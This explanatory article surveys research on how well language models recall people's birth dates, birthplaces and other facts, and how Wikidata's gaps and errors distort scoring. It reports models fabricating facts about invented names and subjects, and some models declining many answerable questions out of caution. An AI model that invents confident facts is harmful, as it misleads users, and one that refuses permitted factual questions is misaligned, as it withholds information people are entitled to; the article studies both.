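| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 61.0% | 84.0% (year) | 40.2% | 61.0% (country) |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 50.0% | 83.3% (year) | 59.5% | 59.5% (city) |

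Ministral's original answers were correct for 122 of the 318 dates. Shortening its answers to the year made another 115 correct, or 59% of its errors. The share was the same for Qwen and 67% for Gemma. Most of the three models' wrong dates therefore had the right year but a wrong day or month, though a few may have been marked wrong only because Wikidata had no exact date to compare them with.

For example, Gemma gave 20 April 1991 for the death of the film director David Lean, which is the right month but four days off. The usual scoring would count this answer as completely wrong, although the model had learned almost all of the date. These results can't show how often gpt-4.1-mini made the same kind of mistake, because Boudourides's philosophers are much more obscure.

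High accuracy after cutting back can also come from vague answers. LFM reaches 87.1% by naming the century, which earns 0.18 each time, and its average score is only 0.03 after errors are subtracted.

Reducing places to the country helped less than reducing dates to the year. The three smaller models still got the country wrong in 36% to 41% of their answers, and their average scores stayed below zero. Some of these errors may come from the processing, since a manual check of 25 place answers found that the program had handled only 21 correctly from start to finish. Ellinger and Groh had already corrected 442 saved answers, which improved the untuned models' results and left the fine-tuned models' results unchanged.

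### Prompts, repeated sampling and fine-tuning

A fixed level loses exact dates that the model knows. It would be better if the model chose the level for each person, and Ellinger and Groh compared four ways to make it do so. The table gives the average score per question, from −1 to 1.

| Model and question | Untuned | "I don't know" prompt | Safe-detail prompt | 20 samples combined | Fixed level | Fine-tuned |
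|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM, dates | −0.74 | −0.71 | −0.74 | −0.36 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral, dates | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.33 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Qwen, dates | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Gemma, dates | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| LFM, places | −0.34 | −0.28 | −0.33 | −0.35 | −0.08 | 0.10 |
| Ministral, places | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.25 | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
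| Qwen, places | −0.19 | −0.08 | −0.17 | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Gemma, places | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The simplest remedy is a prompt telling the model to write "IDK" if it isn't certain. This raised seven of the eight scores, most of them only slightly. The second prompt tells the model to give only as much detail as it is confident about, and to answer more broadly rather than guess. Gemma followed it well enough to get the best result of any method on places, but Ministral scored considerably worse on places than it did with no instructions.

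The third method comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva, who noticed that a model's answers to a repeated question often have a correct part in common. When they asked ChatGPT several times for the birth date of the economist Mark Bils, it gave 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. He was born on 1 December 1958. Their method samples several answers and asks a model for the most specific statement consistent with all of them, here "1958". It raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 models by nearly 20 points when coarser answers also counted as correct.

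On the vital articles, combining 20 samples improved six of the eight scores and gave Ministral and Qwen their best results on places. But it made Ministral worse on dates, and some of LFM's combined answers only repeated parts of the prompt. A small model may produce useful samples but be unable to summarise them. The method also needs 21 replies for every question.

### Training on a model's own agreement

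Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, moves this work to the training stage. Ellinger and Groh asked each model every training question 20 times and looked for the most precise value that at least 16 answers shared. If the answers disagreed about the day but at least 16 agreed on the year 1879, they trained the model to answer "1879". If no value reached the threshold, they trained it to say "I don't know". They did not use the correct answer in Wikidata to choose the value.

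In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) had earlier trained models to give more detailed answers. When a model gave a correct but broad answer, they trained it on a more specific one from their dataset. Ellinger and Groh instead used the model's own agreement, because fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts may increase hallucination.

A control experiment on LFM suggests that agreement between the model's answers matters. Training the model on its own single answers made it slightly worse, while training it on the shared values for the same questions raised its score on dates from −0.74 to 0.04.

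Fine-tuning improved the date scores of all four models and the place scores of the three smaller ones. Separating wrong answers from missing ones helps explain these gains. The study also reports scores that count errors as 0 instead of −1, and the difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers.

| Model and question | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | No answer, before and after |
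|---|---|---|---|
| LFM, dates | 14% → 56% | 86% → 14% | 1% → 30% |
| Ministral, dates | 38% → 69% | 61% → 10% | 0% → 20% |
| Qwen, dates | 61% → 70% | 39% → 19% | 0% → 10% |
| Gemma, dates | 50% → 63% | 48% → 36% | 2% → 2% |
| LFM, places | 31% → 48% | 65% → 8% | 4% → 44% |
| Ministral, places | 44% → 32% | 56% → 6% | 0% → 62% |
| Qwen, places | 40% → 65% | 59% → 18% | 0% → 17% |
| Gemma, places | 59% → 61% | 40% → 39% | 1% → 0% |

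Ministral's dates are the clearest success. It gave far more right answers and far fewer wrong ones, and it did well above any fixed level. Its place score also rose, but mainly because it stopped answering 62% of the questions. LFM got 56% of dates right, but those answers earned an average credit of only 0.32, which falls between the credit for a correct century and the credit for a correct decade.

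Whether fine-tuning helps with places depends on the penalty for errors. If errors count as 0, all four models score lower on places after fine-tuning. On dates, three still improve and Qwen scores slightly lower. A wrong birthplace in a biography is surely worse than a missing one, but whether it should cancel out a correct birthplace is a matter of judgment.

Gemma gained the least from fine-tuning. Its date score rose but stayed well below what it got by cutting every date back to the year. Its place score did not improve and was clearly lower than with the safe-detail prompt. The other models learned to abstain, but Gemma had few examples of abstaining to learn from. Its samples agreed so often that "I don't know" was the answer in only 105 of its 4,339 training examples on the vital articles, compared with 748 of 3,418 for LFM.

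The damage was greater when Ellinger and Groh asked the models about authors, spouses, owners and record labels, none of which they had used for training. Gemma's share of right answers rose from 25% to 36%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 24% to 61%, because it had declined to answer about half the questions before training and now declined almost none. The training was meant to discourage unsupported detail, but it led this model to guess more. Ellinger and Groh suspect that the 80% threshold contributed, but they did not retrain Gemma with a stricter one.

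Vague answers to the same questions can also score well. LFM originally named Jean Racine as the author of the *Henriade*, which is by Voltaire. After fine-tuning, it answered "a French author", which is true and still informative. Ellinger and Groh then compared all the models with a fixed answer, that the work "was written by an author". Under a rule that prefers any true answer to a false one, this answer won more often than it lost against every model, before and after training. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), which applies the same idea to longer texts, warns that vagueness can make a weak system look trustworthy. Evaluations that count coarse answers as correct should therefore also measure how detailed the answers are.

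Larger models can benefit from coarser answers too. Goren and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5.2, for biographies of the 183 people in FActScore's test. Each model split its text into single claims and rated its confidence in each. It then replaced the doubtful claims with the most specific version it was confident about, so an uncertain birth date might become a month or a year. This reduced GPT-5.2's errors by 36% compared with deleting the doubtful claims, averaged over different amounts of retained information. The other models' errors fell by 10% to 26%.

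### When all twenty answers are wrong

Agreement between a model's answers shows that it is confident, but a confident model can be wrong. Gemma gave 1898 as the birth year of the chemist Harold Urey in all 20 samples, but he was born in 1893. Fine-tuning changed its answer from "January 29, 1898" to "1898", which removed the unsupported day and month but reinforced the wrong year. Gemma also gave Nairobi as Jomo Kenyatta's place of death in all 20 samples, although he died in Mombasa.

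Ellinger and Groh acknowledge this problem, and their figures allow a rough estimate of its size. If all the dates on which Gemma's samples agreed had been right, they would have averaged about 0.8 points, given their mix of days, months and years. On the questions set aside for checking the training, they averaged 0.26. Each wrong date lowers the total by about 1.8 points, counting the lost credit and the penalty, so about three in ten were probably wrong. Some of these may be full dates for people whose record has only a year. Requiring all 20 samples to agree raised the average only to 0.36.

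*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for such errors. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, which can lead a model to say correctly that he studied there or wrongly that he was born there. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the researchers found that errors of this kind involve much the same internal processes as correct recall. When they trained a model to decline questions that led to these errors, it declined only 33% of them, compared with 82% of questions where the wrong answer had little connection to the person.

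False associations of this kind are also more common for well-known subjects. They made up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular group and 1% about the least popular. A test on vital articles is therefore likely to produce many of them.

Larger models may not solve the problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had got wrong. As Qwen and Llama models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but errors that stayed the same did not. Methods that rely on agreement between samples did about as well as chance, or worse, at detecting the constant errors. That is almost true by definition, but methods that used the model's internal states also did worse on these errors.

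Agreement can still be useful. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared it with two alternatives on factual and mathematical questions, using small Qwen2.5 models. Agreement between ten samples separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well as the models' stated confidence, and somewhat better than a classifier trained on their internal states. The models stated at least 90% confidence in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, and different ways of asking for it gave almost unrelated results.

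Agreement is thus a reasonable guide to how much detail a model should give, but it doesn't check the facts. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose that models express their doubts in words instead, but this doesn't check the facts either. They call the errors that remain when a model is sincerely confident "honest mistakes", and argue that only more knowledge can correct them.

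A second model can at least help find errors that one model makes consistently. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer. Two unrelated models both putting Urey's birth in 1898 would be much better evidence than 20 answers from one of them, though both could still have learned the error from the same page.

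## Famous and obscure people in larger models

Boudourides tested gpt-4.1-mini on the philosophers. The models in WILA-PopQA and in Ellinger and Groh's experiments had at most 31 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a network has learned. The leading commercial models are probably much larger. Several studies from 2026 tested them on people and other subjects, but mostly asked questions that were easier than giving an exact date of birth.

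### The most-viewed people on Wikipedia

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna in late October 2026. They mainly studied how models label texts, but first checked which people the models could identify. They took the 1,000 most-viewed English Wikipedia articles on people over the previous year and removed five that were not about individuals, including one on a dynasty and one on a legal doctrine. For each of the other 995, they asked whether the model knew a specific real person of that name. If so, it had to choose the person's age bracket, type of occupation and country of residence from short lists. The prompt told the model not to guess and let it answer "unknown".

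| Model | Recognised | Age bracket right | Occupation right | Country right | Claimed to know an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7% | 97.1% | 92.6% | 87.2% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8% | 99.2% | 92.1% | 87.9% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5% | 98.1% | 91.3% | 87.2% | 14.5% |

The three middle columns include only the people each model recognised. The scores are high, but the test was easy because the sample was mostly contemporary celebrities, and the web has a lot of text about them. About three quarters of the sample worked in film and television, sport or music, and most of the rest were politicians.

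An age bracket is also far easier to get right than a date. With only five brackets, each must cover many years, so a model that put someone's birth three years too early would usually still choose the right one.

Country was the weakest of the three fields, even with only six options, whereas citizenship was the strongest field in the tests on philosophers and in WILA-PopQA. Wang and Song attribute the weak result to people who were born in one country, hold the citizenship of another and live in a third. Some of the wrong answers are therefore probably disagreements about which country counts. The question would be clearer for someone who spent their whole life in Prussia.

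The people in the sample are too famous for it to show much about the effect of fame. Claude recognised 94.9% of the most-viewed third and 89.4% of the least-viewed third, but the other two models did slightly better on the least-viewed third than on the most-viewed third.

### Claiming to know people who don't exist

Wang and Song also gave the models invented names that matched each celebrity's region and gender. Claude presented 5% of these names as belonging to a specific real person, GPT nearly 15% and Gemini 20%. A few of these claims may be true, because the researchers excluded only names that belonged to someone with ten or more Wikidata sitelinks. The rates were lower (3% to 11%) for names that combined a celebrity's surname with a different first name, so resemblance to a famous person does not seem to be the main cause.

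These rates matter much more for obscure people than for celebrities. Suppose a model can recall facts about 300 of 1,000 little-known philosophers. If it responds to the other 700 as it does to invented names, Gemini's answers would claim knowledge of roughly 140 of those, and nearly a third of all its claims of knowledge would be unfounded. For Claude, the unfounded share would be about 11%. The real rates could be higher or lower, since an unfamiliar German name in a question about philosophers may prompt more guessing than a name on its own.

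Giordano and Razniewski found a similar problem when they asked for facts about 100 invented subjects, such as the "Valdora Strait". The prompt told models to return an empty list for anything they didn't know. GPT-5.4 still produced facts for 22 of the subjects, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

The models did much better with misspellings. When Wang and Song changed one letter of a celebrity's name, Claude named the intended person 66% of the time, GPT 79% and Gemini 95%. The models should therefore also recognize variant spellings of historical names, if the person is well known.

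People with ordinary Wikipedia articles are much harder for models to recall than celebrities. Giordano and Razniewski tested three models on 100 people and 100 subjects from each of nine other groups, such as events, plants and works of art. All three models had their lowest F1 on people. GPT-5.4's answers were usually right, with a precision of 81.6%, but it recovered only 13.5% of the reference facts. It returned nothing for 32 of the 100 people, and for no more than 16 subjects in any other group.

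Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training has made GPT-5.4 reluctant to discuss people. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that many people with a Wikipedia article are obscure. Comparing living people with dead ones would help separate the two explanations, because privacy should matter less for someone like Kuno Fischer, who died in 1907.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

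When a model gives a wrong date, it may never have learned the right one, or it may have learned it and failed to produce it. The tests on philosophers and in WILA-PopQA cannot distinguish these cases. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built WikiProfile to do so. They tested 13 models on its 2,150 facts, which come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles.

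To find out whether a model has stored a fact, the test gives it the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, usually about 100 words. The model either continues the text or answers a question about the missing part. Because the text resembles what the model saw in training, it should be the easiest possible prompt for the fact. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either version. To pass, it must make eight attempts and get more than half of the gradable ones right.

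The recall test consists of four questions about the fact, asked without the surrounding text. Two are in the original direction, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", and two are in reverse, such as "Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk?". A fact counts as recalled only if the model passes all four.

The researchers also repeated the questions with thinking, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The Gemini and GPT-5 models are trained to do this. For GPT-4.1 and the Gemma models, the researchers asked for the steps in the prompt.

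| Model | Stored | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Stored but never recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.8% | 41.1% | 14.6% | 28.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

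Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored nearly all the facts, but the facts they had stored and failed to recall without thinking made up 26% and 34% of the whole set, respectively. For gpt-4.1-mini, this share was 43%, and only about 15% of the facts were not stored at all. It may therefore have learned the correct dates for some of the philosophers whose dates it got wrong.

The definitions make the gap between stored and recalled facts look larger than a test on historical people would. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as having recalled it only if it passes all four questions. A model with a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, would pass all four only 66% of the time. Tests on philosophers also name the person and ask for the date, and never ask, for example, who was born on 23 July 1824. For facts that GPT-5 had stored,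 it passed both questions in the original direction 82.9% of the time and both reverse questions 74% of the time. So when a question names the person, GPT-5 probably fails to recall closer to one in six stored facts than one in three.

The 100 words of context may also help a model work out an answer it has not stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to remove facts that were easy to guess and switched thinking off for this part of the test, but some educated guesses must remain.

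WikiProfile provides almost no evidence about how well models recall dates of birth. Its facts include dates and people, but Calderon and colleagues give no separate scores for them. Their selection rules also exclude anything in the first clause of an article, where Wikipedia normally puts a date of birth. Their instructions include the birth date of the tennis player Liam Broady as an example of a fact to reject for this reason.

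Someone could adapt the method to philosophers by giving a model the start of a Wikipedia article, such as "Kuno Fischer (", to continue. If the model gave the right date there but not in answer to a plain question, it would have a problem with recall. The test would work only for philosophers who have a Wikipedia article whose current wording the model has seen.

### Rare facts and the effect of thinking

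Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages in their study. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. It recalled without thinking 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3% of the rare ones it had stored.

Multiplying these rates gives overall recall of about 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones. If Gemini had recalled the rare facts it stored as reliably as the popular ones, it would have recalled about 80% of all the rare facts. Facts it hadn't stored therefore explain only about 4 points of the 24-point gap, and failure to recall stored facts explains the other 20. In smaller models, such as Gemma 3 4B, missing facts explain a much larger share of the gap.

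Thinking helps most where plain recall is weakest. It raised Gemini's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. With thinking, the models trained for it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most a fifth of the facts they had not stored. The questions do not require multi-step deduction, so the most likely explanation is that the intermediate text brings up related details that make the stored answer easier to produce, much as the Wikipedia passage does.

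Other tests show smaller and less consistent benefits from thinking. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared 30 models with and without thinking on 1,400 factual questions, most of them about obscure subjects. Thinking improved 18 of the models, and the average gain was only 2.3 points. The effects ranged from a gain of 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to a loss of 11 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains were largest on questions of medium difficulty and disappeared on the hardest.

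The two results can be reconciled. A large model has stored nearly all the facts in WikiProfile, so thinking could help it recall many of them, but many of Li's questions ask for facts that perhaps no model has stored. Li also attributes most of the losses to models becoming more cautious and declining to answer.

Thinking more can also make a model less cautious. Giordano and Razniewski raised Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning effort, a setting for how much it thinks, from low to high. It then returned nothing for 15 of 500 subjects, down from 90. Its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, but precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. More thinking on a list of philosophers might therefore produce more right dates and more wrong ones. The same change had little effect on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

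### From the capital of Norway to Tadekho Hill

Li sorted the questions into seven levels of difficulty using six marker models, which range from one with half a billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the level of the smallest marker that answered it correctly, and the last level has the questions that all six missed. Li dropped questions that a smaller marker answered correctly and a larger one missed.

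| Level | Example | GPT-5.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | capital of Norway | 100% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 100% | 99% | 98% | 79% |
| 3 | year of the Battle of Hastings | 99% | 94% | 64% | 26% |
| 4 | research field of the computer scientist Peter Druschel | 96% | 81% | 36% | 7% |
| 5 | founding year of Eliot, Maine | 95% | 54% | 15% | 6% |
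| 6 | founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 67% | 25% | 6% | 3% |
| 7 | country of Tadekho Hill | 20% | 17% | 8% | 13% |

Larger models clearly answer questions further down the list. However, Li sorted the questions by whether larger or smaller models could answer them, which builds in some of this pattern. The levels also measure obscurity imperfectly. The Battle of Hastings is at level 3, alongside the founding year of Hunan Normal University, presumably because one 7-billion-parameter model got the year, 1066, wrong.

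Scores at the hardest level are a poor measure of knowledge. Gemma 3 270M, a model so small that it answers only 30% of the easiest questions correctly, gets 12% of the hardest ones right, so a good part of GPT-5.5's 20% may also be lucky guesses. Li acknowledges the guessing and notes that at least nine questions are too easy for this level.

Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the average over the seven levels follows a simple formula quite closely (R² = 0.91):

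accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

This gives about 40% for a model with 10 billion parameters, 56% for one with 100 billion and 72% for one with a trillion. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points. Giordano and Razniewski found a similar relation in their own test, where F1 rose with the logarithm of size among ten open models (r = 0.81).

Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models did not recall facts noticeably more accurately than older ones of the same size. Accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. If this also holds for biographical facts, a new small model is unlikely to do much better on obscure philosophers than an old one, even if it is much better at mathematics or programming.

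For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number of active parameters (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). The two mixture-of-experts models in WILA-PopQA had the most total parameters of any models in it, so their low scores may come from their training data or how they handled the questions.

On Li's measure, gpt-4.1-mini scored 67.1% overall, slightly above the older GPT-4o and ten points below GPT-4.1. Its poor results on the philosophers are therefore hard to explain by its size alone.

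### Fame helps with names more than with years

Li took 557 of the questions from Wikidata, so fame can be measured for these without relying on the marker models. The number of sitelinks correlated moderately with the share of models that answered correctly (r = 0.50). For 78 questions, Li also had page views on the English Wikipedia, which correlated much more strongly (r = 0.77). Once the analysis included page views, sitelinks added nothing. The subset is small, but the result suggests that matching people on sitelinks, as Iferroudjene and colleagues did, leaves considerable differences in how much English text exists about them.

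Fame also helped with some facts more than others. Li compared questions with a name as the answer to those with a year, usually the year an institution was founded or a bridge opened.

| Sitelinks | Questions | Names right | Years right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 126 | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| 6–15 | 127 | 61.4% | 53.3% |
| 16 or more | 39 | 72.8% | 47.3% |

From the middle group to the most famous, accuracy rose by 11 points for names and fell by 6 for years. The top group has only 39 questions, so the fall may be due to chance, but accuracy clearly did not improve as much for years as for names. Li explains this with the example of a famous bridge. Thousands of pages mention its name, but very few give its opening date.

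Two other patterns support the idea that recall depends on how often texts state the particular fact. Models knew the founding years of journals better than the journals' sitelinks would predict, perhaps because many bibliographies list journal names and dates. They knew the founding years of towns much less well than predicted, and Li points out that these often appear only in the history section of a town's own article. Models also did better on institutions founded between 1900 and 1950 (40% right) than on those founded before 1800 (25%), although the older ones also had fewer sitelinks.

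People may differ from bridges in this respect, because reference works usually print the years of birth and death after a person's name but give the day and month much less often. Texts that mention a famous philosopher may therefore often include the years but not the exact dates, which would fit Ellinger and Groh's finding that most wrong dates for well-known people had the right year.

Li's only large group of questions about people concerns 345 computer scientists. Models had to name each researcher's field and give one paper, system, institution or co-author. On average, they recognised 7% of researchers with fewer than 100 citations, 38% of those with 1,000 to 4,999 and 59% of those with at least 10,000. Citation counts and the h-index, a measure based on citations, together explained only about 35% of the differences in recognition. Li also emphasises the influence of widely used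 software and distinctive names. After allowing for citations, the recognition rate was 22.6% for researchers with common East Asian surnames and 44.6% for those with unusual names.

Tests on philosophers would be better if they also required the model to name a paper or a colleague. A model can guess that a nineteenth-century philosopher worked on ethics without having learned anything about the person, but it is much less likely to guess the title of a book. Li's scoring gave only half a point for a correct field if the model named no paper or colleague.

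### Models that guess and models that refuse

On the three hardest levels, the models differed greatly in how often they gave a wrong answer instead of declining when they could not answer correctly. GPT-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini did so in 98% to 99% of these cases, the smaller GPT-5 models (mini and nano) in 3% to 4%, and Anthropic's Claude models in 11% on average. Questions about years had the most wrong answers, 37% to 47%, compared with under 1% for capitals. This is partly because the capitals were mostly easy, and partly because a model that doesn't know a year can always produce a plausible one.

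Boudourides thus happened to choose one of the models most likely to guess. It still left 29% of the dates of birth blank, probably because his prompt expressly allowed blanks, whereas Li, in most questions, simply asked for a short, direct answer. A model less prone to guessing would probably have left many more dates blank and had a higher precision, even if it contained no more information about the philosophers.

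Caution can also lower a model's score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's questions, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. At level 5, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. Li thinks most of the difference comes from refusals rather than lost knowledge. This is likely, since successive models rarely lose so much knowledge, but the scores alone can't prove it. Li gives no credit for refusing and no penalty for a wrong answer, so the benchmark favours models that guess. Caution may also explain why Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised fewer celebrities in Wang and Song's test, as it also made the fewest claims about invented names.

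### Checking Wikidata's answers

Li checked the harder Wikidata questions against Wikipedia and primary sources, and found that Wikidata was much more reliable for some types of fact than for others.

| Type of fact | Answers that passed the check |
|---|---|
| where a river ends | 100% |
| founding year | about 95% |
| founder | 75% |
| sculptor | about 70% |
| screenwriter | 50% |
| headquarters | 25% |

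These figures are rough because they rest on only about 120 checks across all types. Headquarters were often out of date, and the creator listed for a sculpture was often the foundry that cast it. The table has no dates of birth or death, and Li collected no questions on birthplaces because the database queries timed out.

The result for founding years is mildly encouraging for tests on historical people, because a year copied from a reference work does not go out of date the way a headquarters location does. But checking founding years would not reveal problems specific to people's dates, such as calendar conversions and year-only dates exported as 1 January.

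Ambiguous questions were a more common fault than wrong answers. Of the 119 changes Li made, 64 added a detail such as a country to the question, 51 replaced the question and only 4 corrected the answer. "In what year was Putnam founded?" could be about a town in Connecticut or a county in Florida. Li later found that 59 of the 345 computer scientists shared their exact name with another established researcher, and excluded them from the final scores. The list of 1,527 philosophers identified by name alone surely includes some similar cases.

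Li's corrections also lowered the apparent difficulty of all the questions from the hardest level to level 5, because models that had seemed wrong were now right. An error in the record can therefore make a fact seem too obscure for any model to know, and such errors become more noticeable as models improve.

### The same philosophers on a stronger model

Repeating Boudourides's test on GPT-5.5 would probably show uneven improvement. On Li's questions, GPT-5.5 beats gpt-4.1-mini by about 40 points at levels 5 and 6, but by only a few points at the easiest and hardest levels. Recall would therefore probably improve most for moderately famous philosophers, such as Fischer and Stumpf. It has little room to improve for Nietzsche, and a philosopher with a two-line record and no Wikipedia article may be too obscure for any model to recall. Recall of birth years should improve more than recall of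 full dates.

A new test would need to separate better recall from greater caution, since newer models may score higher precision just by leaving more answers blank. It could report right, wrong and blank answers for each level of fame, measured by page views, and ask about one person at a time, with thinking both on and off. It should also include a hundred invented philosophers with plausible nineteenth-century names. If a model gives dates of birth for twenty of them, its dates for real but obscure philosophers may be made up too.

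## When the Wikidata record is missing, wrong or disputed

Wikidata's mistakes and omissions may account for most of the marks lost by a model that is right 97% of the time. They matter less for a model that gets three dates in four wrong, which would score badly against any database.

### What an empty field means

An empty field in Wikidata means that nobody has entered a value, not that there is none. *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata* (2026) found dates of birth, occupations and parties for about 98% to 100% of 4,325 speakers, but a place of education for only about 24%. If a model correctly named a university for every speaker, about three quarters of its answers could not be checked against Wikidata.

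The gaps are much larger across Wikidata as a whole. In *Lost and Found*, Graciotti, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) counted 7.0 million uses of "date of birth" and 5.5 million of "country of citizenship" in a copy from March 2025. Wikidata has roughly 12 million people, so about four in ten of their records lack a date of birth and more than half lack a citizenship. In August 2026, *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* examined about 6.5 million of these people and found a birthplace for only 36%.

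Neither study counted influences (P737), but the 1,527 philosophers' records contain about 333 of them, so at most 22% of those philosophers can have any listed. The share among all people in Wikidata is probably far lower, since few editors would add influences to a footballer's item.

These gaps lower precision in a predictable way. Suppose that a share *q* of the influences a model names are true, and that Wikidata lists a share *c* of all true influences. If the model is no more likely to name a listed influence than an unlisted one, then

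measured precision = *q* × *c*

A model that is right 80% of the time would score 20% against records that list a quarter of the true influences. Boudourides measured 9.2%, which could mean that the model was right 92% of the time and the records were 10% complete, or that the model was right 23% of the time and the records were 40% complete. Editors and models both favour famous influences, so measured precision should be somewhat higher than the formula predicts.

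Recall is more reliable here because it counts only influences that Wikidata lists, so blank records can't explain why the model recovered only 11.7% of them. Odd records such as Stumpf's can explain some of the shortfall, and so can caution, since the model named no influences for most of the philosophers.

Fields of work have the same problem, since the records list fewer fields than there are philosophers. A fairer precision score would leave out people whose record is blank, as Fischer's was for influences. Even then, a record that lists one influence or field is rarely complete.

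### How often recorded dates are wrong

*A cross-verified database of notable people, 3500BC-2018AD* (Laouenan, Bhargava and colleagues, 2022) is the largest check of dates. It combined Wikidata with seven language editions of Wikipedia to build a database of 2.29 million people. For each person, it compared Wikidata's year of birth with the year that appeared most often in the Wikipedia editions. Students working with Wikimedia Deutschland's *Unveiling discrepancies* (2024) project compared Wikidata with more specialised sources.

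| Source compared with Wikidata | Details compared | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| seven Wikipedia editions | year of birth | 2.14% |
| seven Wikipedia editions | year of death | 1.64% |
| FIDE, the chess federation | year of birth | about 0.5% |
| MusicBrainz, a music database | dates of birth, death and founding | 6% |
| National Gallery of Art | dates of birth and death | 16% |
| Find a Grave, a cemetery database | birth, death and burial details, including places | 30% |

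Wikidata and Wikipedia rarely disagree by much. Birth years differ by ten years or more for only 0.23% of people, and death years for 0.38%. But the two projects copy from each other, so they can share a mistake, and a model that learned it from Wikipedia would be marked correct for repeating it.

The higher rates in the lower rows may overstate how often Wikidata is wrong, because full dates and places offer more ways to disagree than years do, and the outside source may be wrong instead. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2014), a column in Wikipedia's community newspaper, described a comparison of 938 people who appeared in ten databases. The databases disagreed on 14.4% of the birth dates, but Wikipedia's error rate was 0.75%. Some disagreements came from different people with the same name.

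Direct checks also suggest that errors in basic facts are uncommon. *Survival of the Notable* (2024), a study of Wikipedia's deletion debates, took its data on gender, birth and death mostly from Wikidata and reported that the data were 98% accurate overall and 99% accurate for historical figures. Laouenan and colleagues had students check the entries for 4,999 people in their new database by hand against Wikipedia and Wikidata. The error rate rose from under 0.3% for the 1,000 most prominent people to almost 1% for the least documented. The students were looking for processing errors, so they would have missed a false date that all the sources shared.

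Wrong years in Wikidata are therefore far too rare to explain why nearly three quarters of gpt-4.1-mini's dates for the philosophers did not match. Laouenan and colleagues compared only years, so their results don't show how often Wikidata has the wrong day or month for obscure people.

Wikidata and Wikipedia disagree about citizenship for about 10% of people, more often than they disagree about dates. Laouenan and colleagues attribute most of these disagreements to Wikidata using the state that existed at the time, while Wikipedia more often uses the modern country. For example, Wikidata lists Martin Luther's citizenship as the Electorate of Saxony, but English Wikipedia describes him as German.

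### Ten to thirteen days

A date can also be right in one calendar and wrong in another. The Julian calendar adds a leap day every four years. The Gregorian calendar skips the leap day in years divisible by 100, unless they are also divisible by 400. The two calendars therefore drift apart by three days every 400 years. For a year *Y*, ignoring remainders in the divisions, the gap in days is

gap = *Y*/100 − *Y*/400 − 2

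For 1874, this gives 18 − 4 − 2, or 12 days. (In a year such as 1800, the new gap starts only after February.)

| Period | Gap | Example, Julian then Gregorian |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1700 | 10 days | death of an accused witch, 4 and 14 January 1647 |
| 1700–1800 | 11 days | birth of George Washington, 11 and 22 February 1732 |
| 1800–1900 | 12 days | birth of the Abkhaz writer Dmitry Gulia, 9 and 21 February 1874 |
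| 1900–2100 | 13 days | birth of Dmitri Shostakovich, 12 and 25 September 1906 |

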